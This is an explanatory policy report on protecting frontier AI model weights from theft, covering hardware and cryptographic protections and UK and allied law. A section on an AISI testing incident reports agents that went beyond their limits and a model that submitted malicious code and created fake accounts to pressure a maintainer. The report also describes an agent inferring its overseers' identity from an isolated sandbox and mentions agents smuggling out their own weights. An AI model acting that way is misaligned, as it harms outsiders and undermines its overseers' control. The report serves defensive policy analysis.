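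A side-channel attack works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. The server's operator can still observe how long a protected machine's work takes, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, lists side channels among the threats that AMD's system does not fully cover. These attacks endanger keys more than weights because keys are much smaller. A leak of 1 kilobyte a second would take about 32 years to reveal a one-terabyte model, but a fraction of a second to reveal a 32-byte key. A thief with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted file.

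*CloakLM* (2026) raised doubts about the accelerators too, arguing that someone with physical access could read weights from an accelerator's memory even with confidential computing switched on. This would probably be much harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because the accelerator's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip. An independent security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. Outsiders are likely to find fewer flaws in a system they cannot easily examine, so a short list of known attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

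Confidential computing is strongest against remote hackers and ordinary administrators. It is weaker against a state that can get someone into the server room. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators at SL5 to detect tampering and, in some cases, erase their secrets in response.

### Secure weight modules

A developer could also bind weights to particular hardware, so that a copied file would be useless on any other machine. Software alone has not achieved this. TaylorMLP was meant to let developers publish protected weights that people could run but not recover. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, found weaknesses that let them extract the weights. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a hardware design for small AI chips outside data centres that gives each device its own identity key. The design is not yet a finished chip, and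 someone able to alter the device's memory could corrupt the weights without setting off an alarm.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a sealed unit containing both the weights and the accelerator that uses them. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that sign payments but never reveal the keys. A weight module would similarly accept prompts and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights.

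Inside the module, the weights would sit in write-once memory, separate from the memory used for prompts and answers. Fixed connections would let the chip calculate with the weights but not copy them into the other memory. The module would have no operating system and could perform only the operations needed for inference. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else, and sensors would trigger the erasure of the module's secrets if someone tried to open the case.

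If the module worked as intended, an intruder who controlled the rest of the server would be able to do much less than today:

| Intruder's aim | Ordinary server | Confidential computing | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights using software | Possible | Needs a flaw in the protected software or the chips | No command allows it |
| Copy the weights by tampering with hardware | Possible | Possible with access and skill | Should trigger erasure |
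| Fine-tune away the model's refusals | Possible | Needs access to the weights | Blocked by the write-once store |
| Put prompts to the model | Possible | Often possible | Possible unless the module checks who is asking |
| Shut the model down | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The intruder could still use the model's answers to train another model. The agenda calls this an open problem and suggests returning less information with each answer, adding small random changes to it, or watching for suspicious patterns of questions. A module that only runs models would also leave the training cluster, where every new set of weights begins, unprotected.

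Size is another difficulty, because the banks' devices contain fairly simple chips, whereas the one-terabyte model needs at least six accelerators. A single module would have to enclose all of them, or several modules would have to exchange data over encrypted links. The agenda suggests a target of less than 10% performance loss, but nobody has built a module to test this.

According to the agenda, leading firms estimate that hardware able to resist tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The agenda describes the complete module as "several years" from production. Experts ranked the module eighth in importance among the agenda's priorities, and ranked confidential computing, which developers can buy now, fourth.

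### Cross-domain solutions

Governments have long used cross-domain solutions, devices that let only approved kinds of data pass, to connect secret networks to less secret ones. On a server running a model, the device might accept a prompt only if it is plain text below a certain length, copy the text into a new message, and pass that message on. It would do the same with the model's answer. A weights file or a remote-control session would not fit the permitted format, so the device would block it.

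A cross-domain solution restricts the kind of data that can leave, but not the amount. An intruder could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, so a developer would also need an egress limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the text that has to leave by sending out only a plan in some cases, which less capable models outside would carry out.

The volume of text should not be a serious obstacle. The service with 100 million users described earlier sends 3 terabytes of text a day, an average of under 0.3 gigabits per second. Images and speech involve far more data, and AI agents that run programs or exchange files need formats that are much harder to check. The UK government, which considers cross-domain solutions a British strength, has asked industry how to adapt them to AI without losing performance.

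### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, and the developer multiplies each by a secret number, 7, so the server receives 21 and 35. If the model needs twice the first weight plus four times the second, the server calculates 2 × 21 + 4 × 35 = 182. The developer divides by 7 and gets 26, the correct answer, although the server never saw the real weights. This toy cipher is easy to break, but real systems use the same idea with much stronger encryption.

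With this method, an intruder on the server would never find readable weights, even with physical access to the chips. The machine that decrypts the answers could be small and simple, but it would still need strong protection because its key could also decrypt the weights.

The drawback is that computing on encrypted numbers is slow, because each one takes up much more space than the original and the computer has to stop repeatedly to clear errors that build up during the calculation. The slowdown varies with the method and hardware, but a rough estimate for a neural network is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. At ten thousandfold, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 28 hours, and the document described earlier would cost about $200 instead of two cents. Special-purpose chips should reduce the slowdown, but it is far too large for a commercial frontier model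 today.

### Fingerprints in a stolen model

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model, such as an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Examples include Banerjee's hidden passphrase and the watermark that Brown and colleagues tested. If the secret reply is a random six-digit number, an unrelated model has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, so a match is strong evidence that someone copied the model or trained another on answers containing the secret.

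A thief who suspects a fingerprint may try to remove it by training the model further. Developers can guard against this by hiding several. If further training had an 80% chance of erasing each of 20 fingerprints independently, at least one would survive about 99% of the time. But the same training might erase many at once, and the thief could also filter out strange replies.

Investigators could check a fingerprint if someone published the weights or a criminal sold access to the model. They probably could not if an intelligence service, the kind of thief most able to take the weights, ran the model on a private network.

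When investigators can check a stolen copy, a watermark unique to that copy could reveal which data centre or partner lost it, so that the developer could close the route before the thief took the next model. Proof of theft could also support a prosecution or sanctions.

None of this stops a stolen copy from working. A developer could train a model to perform badly unless each request included a secret password, but a thief could probably remove that requirement by fine-tuning the model, just as fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests.

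## Law and policy in the UK and allied countries

UK law can punish someone who takes AI model weights, but no UK statute specifically requires developers to protect their weights or to tell the government about a theft, so developers can largely decide how well to protect them. American companies hold most of the weights that matter to Britain, which limits what a new UK law could achieve.

### What Britain has at stake

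Britain is an obvious target for anyone misusing a stolen model. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain had suffered cyber attacks on its companies and institutions, and that AI would "multiply the threat" (*PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). Two months later he said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), though that is not evidence of weight theft.

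Britain also hosts people and machines that a thief might target. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. In September 2025 Microsoft announced plans for a supercomputer with more than 23,000 accelerators in Loughton, Essex. A site of that size running a closed model would hold many copies of the model's weights.

The government also tests models. AISI examines some before release, which gives ministers early warning of what a thief could do with them. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. But AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. AISI's access relies on developers' goodwill and has been under threat, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second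 Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the United States and do most of their training there. US law therefore determines most of what they must do to protect weights, and US officials can influence which foreigners may use the models. SC Magazine UK reported that the US government had restricted access to some models by nationality because of fears about jailbreaking. Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, told the magazine that such rules are hard to apply because development teams, suppliers and customers are international.

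Restrictions like these stop law-abiding foreigners from using a model much more reliably than they stop thieves. In the worst case for Britain, a hostile state would run a stolen copy of a model that British defenders were not allowed to use.

### The joint research programme

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the NCSC announced a joint programme to develop better protection for model weights and other sensitive data. Their call for information, which closed on 28 February, listed eight areas that the research might cover:

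- cross-domain solutions adapted to AI
- ways to prove that every part of an AI system is running approved hardware and software
- controls that make weights harder to copy and confirm that a server is running the right ones
- confidential computing that outsiders can verify and that leaks less through side channels
- advanced cryptography, such as computing on encrypted data
- monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, to catch intruders moving around or taking data out
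- better records of what a whole AI system is doing, so that staff can spot and investigate a breach
- defences against attackers who extract a model through its answers

These measures are all technical, and none involves vetting staff or limiting how many can access the weights. The programme could therefore fully succeed and still leave developers exposed to theft by a trusted engineer working for a foreign state.

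The UK government also asked who would buy the new technology and how much investment the threat justified. These are sensible questions, because developers have a weak incentive to pay for the best protection. If they don't buy the technology, the research will have little effect unless the government buys it or requires others to use it.

The call set no date for results. It said only that the government "may" publish a short summary of the responses, and that the responses would help shape pilot projects. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts that runs to 26 October 2026, includes no findings from the programme. DSIT or the NCSC could have published findings separately, and a government might keep research on protecting weights secret.

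### AISI's testing incident

In July 2026 AISI lost control of some of the AI agents it was testing. It had given them internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against people outside the test. The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

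The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. With the NCSC's help, it then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

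The pause was badly timed because in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has advanced hacking capabilities. AISI could still do lower-risk work, and that month it published a study of Astra in simulated settings, but its most realistic tests were on hold.

AISI already had evidence that its test environments revealed more than it intended. In April it reported on an experiment in which it confined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, all of which a foreign spy would want to know.

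Nobody has reported that the July incident exposed any model weights, and testers do not normally need a copy of the weights to test a model's abilities. But AISI sometimes uses models with their safeguards turned off. An intruder who took over one of its test systems could use such a model until somebody noticed, without having to break into the developer's own systems.

### Secure access for outside testers

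Private companies and independent researchers also test frontier models, often with less money for security than a government. The risk they create depends on how deep their access goes. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the tester gets | What a thief inside the tester could take |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Answers, which could be used for distillation |
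| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each answer | Answers, and clues that help to reconstruct parts of the model |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The weights, if the tester can copy them |

The RUSI paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It identifies seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after a test has ended, and rates how severe each would be for six types of access. It also assigns countermeasures to the developer, the tester or both. These countermeasures follow familiar principles, such as giving testers only the access a test requires and ending it on a fixed date.

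The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper calls them indicative. Google supported the project. The framework leaves out government testers, so it does not cover AISI, although much of the advice would apply there too.

If a developer protects its own servers to SL3 but sends the weights to a tester at SL1, a thief only has to defeat SL1. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks happened in much this way. A developer can avoid the problem by having testers work on its premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments without giving them the weights. But the developer then controls the equipment the testers depend on.

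After similar incidents involving its own models, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and imposed new requirements on organisations that carry out high-risk tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. These requirements should reduce the risk of theft, but they also let a company decide who is secure enough to examine it.

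### What UK law punishes

Copying weights is probably not theft in English law, so prosecutors would have to use other offences. In 1978 a court ruled that a Liverpool student who had borrowed an exam paper to read the questions had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information is not property that someone can steal.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the intruder meant to commit a further serious offence. Someone who intentionally or recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage to national security through an unauthorised act on a computer faces up to life in prison. Prosecutors might argue that copying a very dangerous model meets that test, but the argument is untried.

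The Act can also apply to employees. In 1999 the House of Lords held that someone with permission to see certain data commits an offence by going beyond that permission. The law is less clear about an engineer who copies weights as part of the job and makes an extra copy for a foreign agency.

The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Closed weights should easily count as a trade secret, since they are valuable because few people have them. The offender must know, or have good reason to know, that the conduct is unauthorised. The conduct must also be on behalf of a foreign power or intended to benefit one, so the offence does not cover an ordinary criminal gang.

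Both Acts depend on some connection with the UK:

| Theft | Computer Misuse Act | Trade secrets offence |
|---|---|---|
| A gang abroad hacks a data centre in Essex | Yes | No, unless it acts for a foreign power |
| A spy in London copies weights held by Google DeepMind | Yes, if the access is unauthorised | Yes |
| A foreign state's hackers, working from home, copy weights from a British company's servers in the US | Probably not | Yes |
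| The same hackers copy an American company's weights in California | Probably not | Probably not |

The last case would worry the British government most, and US prosecutors would handle it. Even when British law applies, the police cannot arrest an intelligence officer who stays in Moscow or Beijing. Prosecution deters employees and criminals within reach of the courts much more effectively than it deters the states most able to steal weights.

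### What UK law controls

Export and investment rules can stop some lawful transfers of weights. Sending controlled software abroad electronically counts as an export. The UK's control lists concentrate on weapons and dual-use items such as encryption products and advanced chips, and a general-purpose language model does not clearly fall into these categories. A developer may still need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the recipient intends to use the item for weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, for military purposes.

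The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that threaten national security. AI is one of the sensitive sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before buying more than a quarter of certain companies. Ministers can also examine the sale or licensing of assets such as software and designs. The first deal they blocked, in 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use image-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. Ministers could probably stop a British developer from licensing its weights to a similar company.

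Export controls and investment screening do little to prevent theft directly, because thieves don't seek government approval. Investment screening helps indirectly, since it can stop a hostile state from buying into a company whose staff have access to model weights. Ministers could also require better security as a condition of approving a deal, but this would apply only to companies being acquired.

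### What UK law requires

The UK's most relevant guidance for developers is DSIT's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. They include identifying and protecting the system's assets, securing the computers it runs on, and monitoring how it behaves. The code is voluntary, although its main provisions are worded with "shall". The European standards body ETSI has since developed a technical standard from it, which customers can require in contracts.

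The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, comes closer to imposing a duty. It would extend the 2018 rules for essential services, such as energy and water, to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents to their regulator and the NCSC, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The highest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Parliament can change these terms before the bill becomes law.

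On those terms, the operator of a large British data centre would have to protect the systems its service depends on. This would help protect any weights stored there, but the duty covers only the building and its equipment, so it would not extend to copies on a researcher's laptop or a server in Virginia. The duty would also not apply to data centres below the 1-megawatt threshold. A server with eight accelerators uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site just under the threshold could run dozens of them, each with a full copy of the one-terabyte model.

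Data protection law might require developers to secure model weights, although it was not written for that purpose. Language models can memorise personal details from their training data. If a model's weights contain personal data, the law requires appropriate security, and the developer may have to report a breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. However, a developer could dispute that weights are personal data, and the law covers harm to the people described in the data, not what a thief might do with the model.

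The UK's trade secrets regulations of 2018 let a company sue someone who takes its secrets, but only if the company had taken reasonable steps to protect them. This gives developers a reason to guard their weights, though a careless developer would face no fine under the regulations, only a weaker case if it sued over a theft.

### How other countries deal with weight theft

California and the EU have gone further than the UK, although neither requires a developer to stop state hackers. The table covers only what each set of rules does about protecting weights and reporting theft:

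| Rules | Protection | Reporting | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and do what they publish | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours for a critical safety incident | Yes |
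| EU AI Act | Adequate cyber security for the most capable models and the equipment they run on | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state hackers | Within five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| US chip rules | None; they restrict who can get or use the chips | None | Yes, for chips |

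California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promised only SL2 and delivered it would comply. The law requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for spying without causing such harm, the developer would not have to tell California. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of reportable incidents in the RAISE Act, but later amendments brought the Act close to California's text, apparently including the condition about injury.

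The effect of these laws will depend heavily on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. A regulator that questions vague security plans could make the same law more effective than one that only files them.

The EU's five-day rule is the clearest of these provisions on theft, because it applies even if no one has been hurt. The code also exempts models from its security commitments if they are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because stealing such a model would add little to what a thief could get for free. Meta refused to sign the code. It must still obey the Act but can try to show compliance in other ways.

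Under these rules, a developer reports to Californian, New York or EU officials, and Britain has no automatic right to see the reports. If someone stole a closed American model, the British government might have to rely on the developer, the press or its intelligence allies to find out.

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Britain was among the close allies that would have faced few restrictions. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

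Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. One of them, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Energy Department require developers to hand over information for testing, potentially including weights. Any copies of weights the department received would give spies another target, so such a law would need strict security rules for the government as well.

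### Guidance and cooperation among allies

The UK and its intelligence allies have agreed on fairly detailed but non-binding advice for protecting weights. In April 2024 the NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on running AI systems securely. It recommended keeping weights in an isolated store protected by special hardware, and limiting what outside software can retrieve from the model. These measures are sound, and several resemble RAND's requirements for SL3 and SL4.

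Recent guidance has concentrated on AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test very capable agents. These include restricting any channel through which an agent could copy model weights and notifying the government after an incident. But the document defines an incident as significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. This would include an agent smuggling out its own weights, but not theft by a human spy, which would fall under ordinary cyber security guidance.

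Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. It recommends login details that expire quickly, rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and controls that work even if the model misbehaves. AISI had learned the importance of such controls a few months earlier.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with other governments through a ten-member network that includes the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on testing in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI also signed a cooperation agreement with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. These partnerships mainly concern model testing. They would help allies judge how dangerous a stolen model was, but they do not oblige anyone to report a theft.

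In September the UK and US announced an AI and autonomy partnership between their defence ministries. The Prime Minister's Office presents it as a way to detect threats and protect infrastructure (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). Closer military ties could also make American officials more willing to warn the UK about stolen weights.

### From voluntary requests to the Manchester Compact

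The UK government has been asking developers to protect their model weights since 2023. Before that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out practices for them to consider, including security for weights. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to invest in cyber security and in protection against insiders for their unreleased weights, but they did not promise to reach any particular level of security.

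AISI is now trying to make such promises more precise. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out the controls it considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with companies. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development. The development stage matters for theft too, because a thief gains the longest lead by taking a model before its release.

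AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hoped agreed practices could later inform formal standards. A regulator could eventually write such standards into law, and customers or insurers could require them sooner.

On 30 November, Burnham asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). The same day, he told a committee of senior MPs about a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Britain plans to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027.

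The proposed compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The human intervention provisions would do nothing about theft, since a hostile state running a stolen model would have it under full human control. Incident reporting could help a great deal, but only if governments agreed to count the theft itself as an incident, even before anyone had misused the model.

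The compact also faces political obstacles. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump rejects global AI rules. China and Russia, which Britain suspects of wanting to steal Western technology, are also members of the G20. They might sign a general statement about human control, but they are unlikely to help investigate their own intelligence services.

EconoTimes reports that the UK government plans new cyber security reviews and legislation. The legislation would give Parliament an opportunity to address model weights directly.

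### Binding duties or voluntary standards

Supporters of binding rules point out that developers currently judge their own security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, contrasts this with nuclear sites, which the US government sorts into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. The proposal would categorise AI models in the same way and place independent examiners inside the companies. Such a system might require SL3 for the weights of a model that could help criminals and SL4 for the weights of one that could automate AI research.

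Voluntary promises are also easy to change, as Anthropic's 2026 revision showed. A legal minimum would reduce the competitive disadvantage of strong security and could cover models that are never released to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers' security is inadequate for the most advanced models they use internally.

One argument for voluntary standards is that the technology changes quickly. RAND's 2024 estimates of what each attacker could do became outdated once AI agents could hack, and a law passed that year might have fixed the same assumptions in place. Inspections may also lead companies to spend money on paperwork that would be better spent on engineers. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for combining established security practices with new ones designed for frontier AI, and companies can revise a list of such practices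 within weeks.

Britain also has reason to be cautious about imposing costly rules on American developers, because they could respond by delaying model releases in the UK or ending AISI's early access. The government would then know less about the models that a thief might use against it. This objection would be much weaker if the US or the EU imposed similar rules, because companies could not avoid those by limiting Britain's access to their models.

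RAND has outlined several options between strict regulation and leaving companies alone, including a scheme in which the US government authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with more help from intelligence agencies. Britain could copy the first by making weight security a condition of government contracts. It could also attach conditions to public support for data centres. Neither measure would affect a company that did not want government contracts or public support.

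The objections apply most strongly to detailed technical rules and least to a duty to report theft. Reporting doesn't require anyone to choose between encryption methods, and does a company little harm beyond embarrassment. It could also help others a great deal by giving defenders time to prepare.

Suppose a thief needs 30 days to get a stolen model working and the developer discovers the theft immediately. A 72-hour reporting deadline would leave defenders at least 27 days to prepare, the EU code's five-day deadline would leave 25, and a 15-day deadline would leave 15. If the developer took three weeks to discover the theft, the 72-hour deadline would leave six days, and the 15-day deadline would expire after the model was running.

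Any duty to report thefts of model weights would need to come with a minimum standard for monitoring. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting thefts by not looking for them. The reports would also have to be confidential, at least at first, because a public announcement could warn the thief that investigators were close. For Britain, the most useful version would send each report to the National Cyber Security Centre as well as to American officials. Parliament could require this of companies that operate in the UK, but enforcing it for weights held in California would be far easier with the US government's agreement.
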